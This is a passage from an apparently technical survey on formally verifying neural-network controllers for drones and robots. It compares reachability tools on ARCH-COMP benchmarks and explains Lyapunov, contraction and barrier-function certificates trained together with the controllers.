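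In a Taylor model, the starting values serve as the symbols, and only the error interval is subject to wrapping. A third approach is to write out all 50 updates as one computation graph and bound the final state directly in terms of the initial state. This preserves correlations across the whole flight. However, the straight-line bounds inside the graph must hold for every state that could occur at each step, so the tool first needs a rough reachable set, and a large one makes the bounds loose.

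### Results in continuous time

CORA represents the state with polynomial zonotopes and passes the same kind of set through the network. POLAR also uses a single representation for both, based on Taylor models. CROWN-Reach bounds the network with straight lines, as alpha,beta-CROWN does, and substitutes them into a Taylor model of the motion. JuliaReach also uses Taylor models for the motion but passes zonotopes through the network. A fifth tool, immrax, tracks boxes and polytopes. Its whole calculation is differentiable, so engineers can also use it in training, as Shen and Chou do with their own tool in a later case.

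*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) records that CORA verified the quadrotor in 30 seconds at the 2025 competition, while CROWN-Reach took 3,485 seconds. The 2026 times were almost the same, at 33 and 3,466 seconds. CROWN-Reach needed most of an hour because it split the starting set into 1,024 pieces, mainly by position, and verified each one.

JuliaReach could not prove the property in either year, although simulations suggested that it was true. It succeeded only when the starting positions and velocities were within 0.004 of zero instead of 0.4, which shrinks the six-dimensional starting set to a trillionth of its original volume. Verification gets much harder as the starting set grows, so a "verified" result means little unless one knows which starting states it covers.

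### CLIPPER: splitting in the middle of the flight

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) extends the computation-graph approach with a tool called CLIPPER. For each nonlinear term in the equations of motion, CLIPPER computes guaranteed lower and upper values at the points of a grid, then joins them into one faceted surface below the true function and another above it. It then replaces each faceted surface with a flat one whose slope it can tune. Bound propagation can use flat surfaces directly, so the network and the motion become one chain of operations, which CLIPPER repeats for every update up to the horizon.

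When the final bounds are too loose, CLIPPER applies branch-and-bound to the whole chain. It can split the starting region, the network's units, or the state at a later step, such as the drone's pitch after 15 updates. Every possible flight passes through one half or the other at that later step, so a proof for each half covers them all. The tool recomputes its bounds for each half from that step onwards. It chooses the split that the final bound is most sensitive to.

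In a trial on two benchmarks with 96 pieces each, allowing splits inside the horizon reduced the volume of the final set by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7 compared with splitting only at the start, but took 15% to 25% longer. Across all the competition benchmarks, CLIPPER never selected a network unit to split. Most of the looseness came from the equations of motion, so a better network verifier alone would have helped little.

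Akinwande and colleagues compared six tools on twelve problem instances from ARCH-COMP, all converted to discrete time. CLIPPER handled ten, CORA eight, immrax seven, and the other three tools four each. Sampling suggests that the specification is false in discrete time for four of the instances, and a tool was counted as handling those if it computed a reachable set. CLIPPER proved the specification in six instances, CORA in five and immrax in three.

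CLIPPER was also usually the fastest, but it reports each set as an axis-aligned box, which slows it down when the set rotates. On a simple model of a car that turns as it drives, CLIPPER took 79 seconds and CORA took 13. CORA's final sets were the tightest on six instances and CLIPPER's on two. CLIPPER did better on two of the systems with more state variables, a six-variable rotating body and a twelve-variable aeroplane, where CORA reached no result.

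Two of the other tools, OVERTVerify and OvertPoly, turn the network and the motion into one large optimization problem with binary variables. The method is precise, but it works only for ReLU controllers and becomes very slow as the problem grows. On the car, OvertPoly took 3,941 seconds and OVERTVerify took 16,348.

Another way to limit the build-up of error is to compute sets both forwards from the start and backwards from the goal and the forbidden region, as the FaBRIC algorithm does in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026). The backward set for the goal must be an underapproximation, containing only states that are certain to arrive there, while the backward set for the forbidden region must be an overapproximation, containing every state that might arrive there. FaBRIC assumes ReLU units, so it cannot be applied to the quadrotor's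 sigmoid network.

### The same drone, two verdicts

Four tools could accept the quadrotor in the discrete-time test, but none of them resolved it. Two of the four had verified it in continuous time.

| Tool | ARCH-COMP 2025, continuous time | ARCH-COMP 2026, continuous time | Akinwande and colleagues, discrete time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | Verified, 30 s | Verified, 33 s | Inconclusive |
| CROWN-Reach | Verified, 3,485 s | Verified, 3,466 s | Inconclusive |
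| JuliaReach | Unknown | Unknown | Not tested |
| NNV | Unknown | Did not enter | Not tested |
| immrax | No result listed | No result listed | Inconclusive |
| CLIPPER | Did not enter | Did not enter | Inconclusive |
| OvertPoly, OVERTVerify | Did not enter | Did not enter | Cannot accept sigmoid units |

The discrete test was in one respect easier, because it required the drone to reach the height band but not to stay there. The difference lies in the motion. The discrete version uses forward Euler integration, which assumes that the state keeps changing at its present rate until the next update:

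x(k + 1) = x(k) + 0.1 · f(x(k), u(k))

For a level drone, the exact height after one interval is h + 0.1v + 0.005u₁/m. The Euler formula drops the last term, so a change in thrust affects the height one update late. Delays tend to make feedback less stable, so the drone may settle less well in the discrete test than in the continuous one. The tools also differ between the two tests. CROWN-Reach has no discrete-time mode, so the team had to rewrite part of it. An "inconclusive" entry could result from a loose bound, a software error or a false property.

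Euler integration can certainly make a true property false. One ARCH-COMP benchmark, TORA, is a cart on a spring, steadied by a small rotating weight. Without the weight, the cart's position x₁ and velocity x₂ trace a circle of constant radius. An Euler step of length δ changes the radius:

(x₁ + δx₂)² + (x₂ − δx₁)² = (1 + δ²)(x₁² + x₂²)

With δ = 0.5, the radius triples in ten steps, and the weight is too weak to offset this growth. Two of the TORA controllers must bring the cart into a goal region. CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach and immrax all proved that both controllers do this in continuous time, but the controllers miss the region in the discrete version.

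The same formula casts doubt on one of the discrete-time results. A third TORA controller has to keep all four state variables between −2 and 2 for 20 steps, and the published definition sets the step length δ to 1. If the system starts in the middle of the allowed starting region, at x₁ = 0.65 and x₂ = −0.65, and we ignore the weight, the cart's position goes to 0, then −1.3, then −2.6. The weight can change the third position by at most 0.3, so the cart leaves the safe region at the third step whatever the controller does. The same is true of every other allowed start. Yet the results list this instance as proved safe by CLIPPER and four other tools. Either the experiments used a different step length from the published one, or those five results are wrong.

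### What "verified" refers to

For an inverted pendulum in the same competition, whether the safety property holds depends on how time is modelled. The pendulum's angle has to stay between 0 and 1 radian from half a second onwards. If the network updates every 0.05 seconds and the pendulum moves continuously in between, the property holds, and CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved it. The current version of immrax instead treats the network as reacting continuously, and under that assumption a pendulum starting from one corner of the starting set is not within the range by half a second. The property is also false in the Euler version. The first model is the most faithful to a real pendulum with a digital controller, but the margin is too thin to be reassuring, because the property fails under either of the other two.

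Some benchmark specifications are false in continuous time too. Tools showed that the competition's aeroplane and one of its double pendulums leave their safe regions from specific starting points. CORA first runs random simulations. If one violates the specification, CORA recomputes that trajectory with reachable sets to account for the simulation's numerical errors. A counterexample confirmed this way is solid evidence that the controller is faulty, or at least that it does not meet the given specification.

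The published results also need careful reading. CORA is marked as having verified the controller that balances a pole on a cart, but only for a starting set with each side cut to 40% of its original length, or about 2.6% of the original volume. That controller updates every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, and Sasaki and colleagues suggest that most tools fail because of the large number of updates. For the rotating body, they list the property as false in their table of immrax results but write in the accompanying text that immrax verified it.

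### Wrong answers, rounding and checkable proofs

Verifiers, like other programs, have bugs, and a false "verified" is harder to catch than a false report of a violation. Anyone can expose a false violation by running the network on the supposed counterexample. Exposing a false "verified" requires a counterexample that the verifier did not find, so the error can go unnoticed for years. VNN-COMP, the competition for single networks, has the same difficulty because its organizers usually do not know the right answer in advance. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation therefore has to supply a valid counterexample.

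Some VNN-COMP benchmarks therefore exist to catch faulty verifiers. Ladner and colleagues describe one, SoundnessBench, whose designers planted counterexamples that standard search methods are unlikely to find, so a faulty tool may well wrongly report "verified". Another, SAT ReLU, turns 100 random logic formulas into networks, much like the 3-SAT construction in the previous section. Its designer knows which 50 of the formulas have solutions, and so knows the correct answer for each one.

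Rounding can make it unclear whether a verification tool's answer is correct. Suppose a property requires an output to stay below zero, and the output's true maximum is −0.00005. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that met the constraints to within a small tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.0001, one tool could correctly prove this property while another received credit for a false counterexample. In 2026 the organizers required counterexamples to meet the input constraints exactly. If the output falls short of violating the property by no more than 0.0001, the tool that reported the counterexample still gets its points, but the result no longer counts against a tool that proved the property.

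Outward rounding removes this uncertainty from the verifier's arithmetic. The verifier stores each number as an interval and, after every operation, rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, so the interval always contains the exact value. For example, a computer working to four digits would store one third as the interval from 0.3333 to 0.3334 instead of as 0.3333. JuliaReach uses interval arithmetic for the drone's motion, while alpha,beta-CROWN runs in ordinary 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic, which is faster. Outward rounding does not cover rounding in the drone's processor, but an engineer can bound that error and add it to the loop as a small disturbance on each command.

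Checkable proofs guard against bugs as well as rounding. The verifier writes out its evidence, and a much simpler program checks it. Suppose a verifier claims that no x and y satisfy all three of these conditions:

x + y ≤ 1, x ≥ 0.7, y ≥ 0.5

Adding the last two gives x + y ≥ 1.2, which contradicts the first. The evidence is the instruction to add those two lines, which a short program can do using exact fractions. For a ReLU network, the evidence is a list of every split, with such a contradiction for each piece. This list can become very long. For the drone's flowpipe, the evidence could be the list of Taylor models. Finding a suitable error interval takes trial and error, but confirming one takes a single integration, as in the drag example.

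Agreement between unrelated tools is weaker evidence, but it is available now. CORA and CROWN-Reach both verified the quadrotor in two consecutive years. They share little code and use different methods to bound the network's outputs and the quadrotor's motion, so a bug is unlikely to produce the same wrong answer in both. However, a mistake in the equations given to both tools would affect them equally.

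### How training affects the proof

The verifiers took the quadrotor's network as given, and nothing in the benchmark suggests that its designers trained it to be easy to verify. Another ARCH-COMP benchmark shows how much such training can matter. In it, a simulated robot with four state variables has to pass an obstacle and reach a goal within six seconds, controlled by one of two networks of the same size. The first network was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, while each training step for the second used a set of nearby states instead of a single state.

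In 2026, CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first network and 2.3 seconds to verify the second. CROWN-Reach had to cut the starting set into 640 pieces for the first and 25 for the second, and JuliaReach could verify only the second. The robot, the obstacle and the goal were the same for both networks, so the difference comes from the training.

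## A hovering quadrotor: training the controller and its stability proof together

Besides making a network easier to verify, training can produce the function that a stability proof relies on, by adjusting that function and the controller together. Since 2021, several groups have tried this on the same problem, making a quadrotor settle into a hover, so their methods can be compared.

### One step that covers all time

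A Lyapunov function V gives every state a number. The number is zero at the target x*, here a level hover at the origin, and positive everywhere else. To prove that the drone settles, an engineer chooses a box B of states around the target and a threshold ρ, and shows that

V(x') ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and x' is in B, for every x in B with V(x) < ρ

where x' is the next state and κ is a fixed fraction, such as 0.01.

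This condition mentions only one step, but it covers the whole flight. Let S be the set of states in B with V below ρ, and suppose the drone starts in S. After one step it is still in B, and V is lower than before, so it is still in S. The condition therefore applies again, and after t steps

V(x_t) ≤ (1 − κ)^t V(x₀)

With κ = 0.01, V falls below 1% of its starting value in 459 steps, or less than five seconds if the controller acts every 0.01 seconds. V can approach zero only near the target, so the drone always settles there if it starts in S. A set of starting states with this property is called a region of attraction.

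The verifier propagates a set of states forward by at most one step, so over-approximation error does not compound as it does when computing reachable sets over many steps. However, the verifier has to check every state in S, and the method requires finding a suitable V.

The requirement that x' stays in B is needed because the state moves in jumps. Without it, the drone could jump to a state outside the box where V is small but nobody has checked what happens next. The requirement also means that a drone starting in S never leaves the box, so if the box is 1.5 metres wide, the drone needs no more room than that.

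Raising the threshold ρ enlarges the region S, but if ρ is too high, S includes a state from which V does not fall. In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) find the largest workable ρ by bisection, running the verifier at each step.

Earlier methods used a stricter rule that required V to fall everywhere in B, then chose the largest ρ for which S stayed within the box. Yang and colleagues show how much of the box this can leave uncertified with a two-dimensional example in which x' = 0.9x, V is the squared distance from the origin, and B is a square. Every start in the square converges, but the old rule certifies only the circle inside it, which is 79% of the area. In six dimensions, the corresponding ball would fill just 8% of the box. For the quadrotor, some states in the box always violated the old rule, so no proof was possible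 under it.

### The planar quadrotor

The planar quadrotor is a simplified drone that moves in a vertical plane and has a rotor at each end. Its six state variables are its horizontal position p, its height h, its tilt θ, and the rate at which each changes. The two actions are the rotor thrusts u₁ and u₂:

p″ = −(u₁ + u₂) sin θ / m

h″ = (u₁ + u₂) cos θ / m − 9.81

θ″ = d(u₁ − u₂) / I

Here m is the mass (0.486 kg), d is the distance from the centre to a rotor (0.25 m), and I is the drone's resistance to rotation. The drone can move sideways only by tilting, which reduces its lift. Each rotor can produce up to 1.25 times the drone's weight. The usual box of states allows the drone to be up to 0.75 metres from the target in each direction, tilted by up to 90 degrees, moving at up to 4 metres per second along each axis, and rotating at about half a turn per second.

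### Exact checks by mixed-integer programming

Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021), in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, made the controller, the Lyapunov function and the dynamics model all out of ReLU-type networks. Every part of the condition is then made of straight pieces, and a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables can only be 0 or 1, can represent it exactly. For a unit w = ReLU(z) whose input lies between l < 0 and m > 0, the program contains

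w ≥ 0, w ≥ z, w ≤ mβ, w ≤ z − l(1 − β), with β = 0 or 1

Setting β = 1 forces w = z, and β = 0 forces w = 0. The solver looks for the state in the box where V(x') − (1 − κ)V(x) is largest. If the maximum is zero, V falls as required throughout the box. Otherwise, the solver returns the worst violation, which training uses to correct both the controller and V.

Dai and colleagues tried two kinds of correction: adding the violating states to a growing training set, and adjusting the networks directly to lower the maximum the solver found. On the planar quadrotor, both methods took about 20 minutes for a small box and a day for a larger one. On a full quadrotor with twelve state variables, the direct method took 66 hours on average, while the growing training set had not produced a result after five days. Each ReLU adds a 0-or-1 variable, which in the worst case doubles the solver's work.

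In simulation, the planar controller reached the hover from 9,996 of 10,000 random starts, some slightly outside the verified box. A standard linear controller reached it from only 8,078, mainly because it commanded more thrust than the rotors could deliver.

However, the proof applies to a drone whose motion follows the fitted network, while the simulations used the physics equations. The network's mean squared error was around one in a million for the planar drone, but a small average error does not bound the worst-case error, so the proof does not carry over to the physics equations. For the twelve-state drone, the error was about a hundred times larger, and V sometimes rose during simulated flights, which the theorem rules out for the fitted network. The drone still reached its hover every time. A more accurate network would have been too large for the solver.

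### Training on counterexamples

Yang and colleagues kept the physics equations, sines and cosines included, because alpha,beta-CROWN can bound them directly. Their controller is tiny, with two hidden layers of eight units. For the quadrotor, V is not a network at all but a quadratic function:

V(x) = (x − x*)ᵀ(εI + RᵀR)(x − x*)

Here I is the identity matrix, ε is a small positive number and training adjusts the matrix R. This form is positive away from the target whatever R is, so only the decrease of V and the requirement to stay in the box need a proof. They combine the two into one measure of violation:

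q(x) = min{ ReLU(V(x') − (1 − κ)V(x)) + c·H(x'), ρ − V(x) }

H(x') is how far the next state lies outside the box, and c is a positive weight. Outside S, the second term is zero or negative, so q cannot be positive. Inside S, q is positive exactly when V does not decrease fast enough or the drone leaves the box. The proof is complete when q ≤ 0 throughout B.

Counterexample-guided training alternates between searching for states where q is positive and adjusting the controller and V to reduce q at those states. The search starts at random points and follows the gradient of q uphill. Unlike the mixed-integer program, it can miss violations, but it is fast enough on a graphics processor to run throughout training. The sound verifier runs only after training.

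The loss needs two more terms. With q alone, training could succeed by making V so large that S shrank to almost nothing. Yang and colleagues therefore pick states that S should contain and penalize any where V exceeds ρ. They also penalize large weights, which tends to tighten the verifier's bounds. Verifying the planar quadrotor took 1.1 hours.

A comparison with an earlier verifier by Wu and colleagues, on a planar aircraft called PVTOL with six state variables, exposed a mistake that no improvement in bounding would have revealed. The earlier program checked a box in which each variable was at most 1 in magnitude. It was meant to skip only a small region around the target where all six variables were below 0.1 in magnitude, which is a millionth of the box. Instead, it skipped every state in which any one variable was below 0.1, which is 47% of the box. After the correction, the earlier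 method could no longer train a controller that passed verification.

**Flying by lidar.** A real drone has to estimate its state from sensors. In a second version of the problem, the planar quadrotor must hold its height one metre above the ground, using only a lidar that measures distance along six downward rays. It has no need to control its horizontal position, which leaves four state variables. A second small network, the observer, corrects a running estimate x̂ of the state:

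x̂' = f(x̂, u) + φ(x̂, y − h(x̂)) − φ(x̂, 0)

Here y is the actual lidar reading and h(x̂) is the reading the drone would get if its estimate were right. When the two agree, the network terms cancel and the estimate follows the dynamics model. The controller acts on the estimate, so estimation errors affect the flight. The proof therefore covers the four true values and the four estimation errors as one system with eight variables.

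Yang and colleagues verified this system in 8.9 hours, producing the first formal stability proof for a quadrotor with a neural controller and observer. The proof assumes noise-free lidar and allows uncertainty only in the starting state and the first estimate of it, which can be wrong by up to 5 centimetres in height and 18 degrees in tilt.

### Training on the verifier's bounds

Removing counterexamples makes a controller more likely to be safe, but not necessarily easier to verify. Compare two networks that compute the same action:

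u = −0.5 ReLU(x)

u = 10 ReLU(x) − 10.5 ReLU(x)

The second network uses two separate units that receive the same input. In both networks, u is never above zero. For x between −1 and 1, the straight-line bounds described earlier prove exactly this for the first network. For the second, they bound each unit separately, so even with the best choice of the free slope they show only that u is at most 5. A search for counterexamples gives the same result for both networks, because they produce the same u in every state, but a loss that includes the bounds penalizes the second.

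Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, put the bounds into the loss. Their method, CT-BaB, divides B into smaller boxes and uses bound propagation to compute, for each box b, a number Q(b) that q certainly does not exceed anywhere in b. The loss is

L = average over all b of [ ReLU(Q(b) + ε) + λ ReLU(q(x_b) + ε) ] + L_region

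where x_b is the worst state that a gradient search finds in b. The small margin ε, set to 0.0001, pushes both quantities slightly below zero. The second term has a weight λ of only 0.0001, and it removes obvious violations early so that training can concentrate on the bounds. The last term enlarges the region of attraction. It draws random states from B and, whenever too few of them lie in S, pushes V down at those outside.

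Earlier certified training mostly dealt with small regions, such as slight changes to a single image. Here the guarantee has to cover the whole of B, and bounds over such a large box are too loose to guide training. Cutting B finely from the outset would waste effort on regions that are easy to prove. CT-BaB starts with a coarse grid and, after each pass through the data, halves every box for which Q(b) is still positive. It chooses the dimension i to cut by

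i = argmin over j of [ L(b_j⁻) + L(b_j⁺) ]

where b_j⁻ and b_j⁺ are the halves that a cut along dimension j would produce, and L of a box is its contribution to the loss. In other words, it tries every possible cut and keeps the one that helps most.

For the planar quadrotor, the number of boxes grew from 46,336 to 29 million. Halving every side of every box twice would have produced 190 million. By the end of training, 95.6% of the boxes passed without further splitting. The complete proof still required alpha,beta-CROWN, which started from these boxes and examined another 154 million pieces.

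### What the comparison shows

Shi and colleagues used the same physical models and network sizes as Yang and colleagues, and ran the earlier team's code to measure its training time.

| Version | Method | Training | Verification | Total | Volume of region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full state | Counterexamples | 8.1 min | 1.1 h | 1.24 h | 3.29 |
| Full state | CT-BaB | 1.5 h | 49 s | 1.51 h | 54.39 |
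| Lidar | Counterexamples | 7.5 min | 8.9 h | 9.02 h | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Lidar | CT-BaB | 2.0 h | 0.8 h | 2.8 h | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

CT-BaB verified the full-state controller 80 times faster, over a region 16 times larger. With lidar, verification was 11 times faster and the region was 164 times larger. Larger regions are normally harder to verify, so these results are good evidence that building the verifier's bounds into training works.

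The time saving is smaller when training is included. For the full-state drone, CT-BaB moved work from verification to training and took slightly longer overall. This can still be worthwhile, since the resulting guarantee was much stronger. CT-BaB was faster in total only for the lidar version, where post-hoc verification took most of a working day.

Much of the speed also comes from reusing the boxes. When alpha,beta-CROWN started again from the undivided box, the full-state proof took 144 seconds instead of 49, and the lidar proof was unfinished after 12 hours. Even without the reused boxes, the trained full-state network was about 27 times faster to verify. For lidar, the comparison cannot separate the effect of an easier network from the effects of a larger region and a better starting point.

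The regions differ much less in width than in volume, because volume multiplies across dimensions. A region with 16 times the volume in six dimensions is about 1.6 times as wide in each, and one with 164 times the volume in eight dimensions is about 1.9 times as wide. The regions are also small compared with the boxes around them. Going by the published box sizes, the CT-BaB region fills about 1% of the full-state box and 0.1% of the lidar box, while the earlier lidar region fills less than 0.001%. Some of this is unavoidable with a quadratic V, because its regions are ellipsoids, and the largest ellipsoid that fits inside a six-dimensional box fills only 8% of it. For a pendulum with two state variables, CT-BaB certified 88% of the box.

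The two set-ups don't match exactly. Shi and colleagues list a tilt limit of 180 degrees and four lidar rays, while Yang and colleagues list 90 degrees and six rays. The two methods also use different loss terms to enlarge the region, and CT-BaB trained for over ten times as long. Giving the counterexample method the same training time and region loss term would better isolate the effect of the bounds.

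Neither method has been tested on a physical drone, and both proofs assume exactly known equations with no wind, sensor noise or motor delay. The time discretization is more careful than in the Euler version of the ARCH-COMP quadrotor. The full-state model uses steps of 0.01 seconds and includes the effect of thrust on position within each step. The comparison doesn't show how either method would perform with a learned dynamics model or with all twelve variables of a real quadrotor.

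The competition for network verifiers now includes a version of this problem with learned dynamics. Ladner and colleagues describe the LSNC-ReLU benchmark, in which a shallow ReLU network replaces the planar quadrotor's equations and CT-BaB supplies the controller and V. Because this removes the sines and cosines, tools that support only ReLU networks can enter. In each test, the tool must prove the stability condition on a randomly chosen ring of states, c₁ < V(x) < c₂. Proving it for a few rings does not establish stability, because the drone has to pass through all the others on its way to the target.

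### Following a path: contraction

The proofs so far need a fixed target, but a drone that follows a path has a target that moves. Contraction theory deals with this by looking at the distance between two trajectories instead of the distance to one point. In a contracting system, any two trajectories x(t) and y(t) approach each other at an exponential rate:

D(x(t), y(t)) ≤ e^(−ct) D(x(0), y(0))

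If y is the planned path, the drone converges to it from wherever it starts. A single proof can therefore serve many paths.

With one state variable, the condition for this is easy to derive. Suppose x changes at the rate F(x), and two trajectories are a tiny distance δ apart. The distance then changes at the rate F′(x)δ, so it shrinks if F′(x) ≤ −c everywhere. With more variables, F′ becomes a matrix J of partial derivatives. Ordinary distance may now grow for a while before it shrinks. A drone that is in the right place but tilted will first drift away, for instance. The remedy is to measure distance with a matrix M(x) that gives some directions more weight than others, so that δ has the squared length δᵀMδ. The trajectories contract if

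MJ + JᵀM + Ṁ + 2cM ⪯ 0

where Ṁ is the rate at which M changes along the motion, and ⪯ 0 means that the matrix on the left has no positive eigenvalue. As with a Lyapunov function, the condition concerns one state at a time, and training can search for M and the controller together.

Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, did this for a quadrotor with ten state variables. Part of their contribution is to rewrite the condition so that its bounds are tighter. They write M in terms of another matrix Θ. With a single variable, M = Θ² and the left-hand side has two equivalent forms:

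2Θ²J + 2ΘΘ̇ + 2cΘ² = 2Θ(Θ̇ + Θ(J + c))

Let Θ lie between 0.5 and 1, Θ̇ between −2 and −1.5, and J between −1 and 1, with c = 0.5. Interval arithmetic on the left form gives a range from −5.75 to 1.5, which is too wide to prove contraction. On the right form it gives −5 to 0, which is enough. The left form uses Θ in more places, so interval arithmetic loses more of the correlation between its terms.

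An older theorem about interval matrices makes it possible to check every ten-by-ten matrix within the computed bounds by testing 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations of extreme entries instead of all of them, which number more than 10³⁰. A graphics processor can run these tests in parallel. The bounds go into the training loss, as in CT-BaB, and the region grows gradually to full size. Training took 644 seconds on a desktop computer and ended with a proof for positions within 10 metres of the origin, speeds up to 5 metres per second along each axis, and roll and pitch up to 22.5 degrees. The program needed to divide the region into only 100 pieces, splitting only the roll and pitch ranges. Position and velocity enter this drone's equations only linearly, which probably helps explain why so few pieces were enough.

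To follow a planned path y(t) with planned actions v(t), the drone applies

u = π(x) − π(y(t)) + v(t)

This takes two passes through a small network, whereas some earlier contraction controllers had to solve an optimization problem during flight.

The guarantee is weaker than the size of the region suggests. Harapanahalli and colleagues prove that trajectories contract while they are inside the region, but not that they stay there, and some simulated flights left it before returning. They give a simple test for staying inside. With their constants, the ordinary distance between the drone's state and the path could grow about sevenfold before it shrinks, so the test requires the drone to start seven times closer to the path than the path is to the region's edge. In level flight the nearest edge is the tilt limit, at 0.39 radians. Although the region is 20 metres wide, the test then covers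 a starting position error of only about 5.5 centimetres, and only if the drone's other variables are exactly right. The true margin may be much larger. The proof also places no limits on the actions, which in this model are the rotation rates and the rate of change of thrust, so a real drone may be unable to carry out the controller's commands.

### Disturbances, and an arm with eight state variables

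A steady wind or a badly estimated load can stop a robot from ever settling exactly. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, therefore prove that the state ends up close to the target and stays there. They work in continuous time, where V must fall at a sufficient rate:

∇V·f(x, π(x)) + ‖∇V·G‖ e(x) ≤ −w(x)

The first term is how fast V changes without a disturbance. The second is the most that a disturbance of size e(x) can add to that rate, which it does by pushing in the direction that increases V fastest. The matrix G shows which state variables the disturbance affects, and w(x) is the required rate of decrease. The condition applies everywhere in the region except in a small ball around the target, where even a small disturbance can outweigh the controller's correction.

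Wei and colleagues use networks with a built-in limit on how steeply the output can change, and from this they derive limits on the output's curvature. The curvature limits make branch-and-bound more efficient. With bounds based on slope alone, the worst-case number of boxes for n state variables grows in proportion to (1/δ)ⁿ, where δ is the precision required. For smooth functions, bounds that also use curvature reduce this to (1/δ)^(n/2). With eight variables, halving δ then multiplies the worst-case number of boxes by 16 instead of 256.

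The growth is still exponential, and the measured times reflect it. On a graphics processor, verifying that V decreases took less than a second for a pendulum, 13 seconds for a pole on a cart, 506 seconds for the planar quadrotor and 9.5 hours for a SCARA arm, a common factory robot, modelled with eight state variables. Checking that the arm's V was positive took nine seconds, because that check involves neither the controller nor the arm's motion. Halving the limit on the slope of V cut the 9.5 hours to 5.1 hours, though a tighter limit also restricts the functions that training can find.

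Two established verifiers could not check the decrease condition for the quadrotor or the arm. The solver dReal ran out of time, and alpha,beta-CROWN returned invalid numbers for the quadrotor and an internal error for the arm. Since alpha,beta-CROWN did verify the discrete-time quadrotors, the problem may be the form of this condition, which includes the derivative of a network.

The disturbance term can also cover errors in the dynamics model. If the model's predicted rate of change is never wrong by more than e(x), the proof also holds for the real robot. Wei and colleagues treat finding such a bound as a separate problem. A later section describes how others bound the error for arms, drones and rope.

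## A drone among obstacles: proofs for a fixed number of steps and proofs for all time

Stability proofs do not account for obstacles. There are two main ways to prove that a learned controller avoids them. The first computes reachable sets over a fixed number of steps. The second uses a barrier function. Like a Lyapunov function, it requires checking only one instant at a time, and its guarantee has no time limit.

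### Training for a longer and longer horizon

In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) trained a drone controller by reinforcement learning, in which the controller learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, here for flying to a goal. They also required a proof that the drone hits none of five obstacles during its first K steps, where K is fixed. Their dynamics model is a small ReLU network fitted to the drone's equations, so alpha,beta-CROWN can bound the controller and the model as one long network.

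Bounds over many steps are too loose to train on from the outset, so the method lengthens the horizon one step at a time. It starts from a controller trained by an existing method and divides the starting region into cells. In phase k, the verifier computes a box for each cell that contains every state the drone can be in after k steps. If the box overlaps an obstacle, the training loss includes a penalty. Along one axis, for an obstacle from a to b and a box from l to m, the penalty is

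max(m − a, 0) · max(b − l, 0)

This is zero when the two don't overlap. For an obstacle from 0.6 to 0.7 and a box from 0.5 to 0.62, it is 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004. Training can reduce it by steering the drone away or by making the box narrower. The next phase begins when every cell passes, or after a set number of attempts.

Adjusting the controller to be safe at step 30 can make it unsafe at step 10, so the method keeps a list of cells that came close to an obstacle in earlier phases and continues to penalize them.

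Differentiating through dozens of copies of the controller and model would exhaust a graphics processor's memory, so Wu and colleagues save the boxes at intermediate steps and restart the calculation from them. For the planar quadrotor with a 20-step horizon, this cut the time for 20 rounds of training on one cell from 152 seconds to 20 seconds. Each restart discards the correlations between state variables, which loosens the bounds, but training also tends to shrink the boxes. The method calculates several steps past the last saved box, because a controller trained for only one more step can leave the drone just short of an obstacle and flying straight at it when a phase ends.

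Some cells still fail after the last phase. The method groups them by the obstacle the drone might hit, fine-tunes a copy of the controller for each group, and verifies again until every cell has a controller that passes. This process isn't guaranteed to end, but it did in all the experiments. In flight, the drone uses the controller assigned to its starting state throughout. The planar drone needed four controllers for fixed obstacles and two for moving ones. For a full quadrotor with twelve state variables, a single controller covered only 74.7% of the starting region.

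| Task | Verified steps | Best baseline | Reward | Highest baseline reward | Safe for 500 steps | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planar, fixed obstacles | 50 | 14 | 401 | 411 | 100% | 99.9% |
| Planar, moving obstacles | 50 | 8 | 364 | 374 | 100% | 99.7% |
| Full quadrotor, fixed obstacles | 15 | 4 | 122 | 145 | 100% | 88.3% |

The baselines are six existing methods for safe reinforcement learning. None of them trains on the verifier's bounds, so their controllers may be safer than their short verified horizons suggest. The last two columns, which come from simulations of ten million starting states, are a fairer test of behaviour. Only the new method had no failures in these simulations. Its reward was slightly lower than the highest-scoring baseline's for the planar drone and about 16% lower for the full quadrotor.

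Each step lasts 0.02 seconds, so the proofs cover one second of flight for the planar drone and 0.3 seconds for the full quadrotor. The moving obstacles travel only 1 to 3 centimetres during that one second. The 0.3-second proof is still not trivial, because the full quadrotor starts 5 to 25 centimetres above the ground and would crash within a quarter of a second with its rotors off.

The published coordinates for the full quadrotor don't quite fit the 100% figures. One obstacle shares a face with the starting region, at x = 0.5. If a level drone starts at this face and drifts towards the obstacle at 0.05 metres per second, it will be inside the obstacle one step later, whatever the controller does. Either the experiment used slightly different coordinates, or those figures are wrong for starts along that face.

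All these proofs concern the fitted network, which for the planar drone has only two layers of six units. The work gives no bound on how far the network's predictions can be from the real motion.

### Why a barrier works for unlimited time

A barrier function h gives each state a number that is negative in every unsafe state. The safe set C contains the states where h is zero or more. If the state changes at the rate f(x, u), the barrier condition is

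max over allowed u of ∇h(x) · f(x, u) ≥ −γh(x), for every x in C

The left side is the fastest rate at which any allowed action can raise h, or the slowest at which h must fall. The constant γ is positive. With γ = 0.6, h may fall at 0.6 per second where it equals 1, but at only 0.06 per second where it equals 0.1, and at the edge of C it may not fall at all. If the drone always takes an action that meets the condition, then

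h(x(t)) ≥ h(x(0)) · e^(−γt)

The right side never becomes negative if the drone starts in C, so the drone never leaves C, however long it flies.

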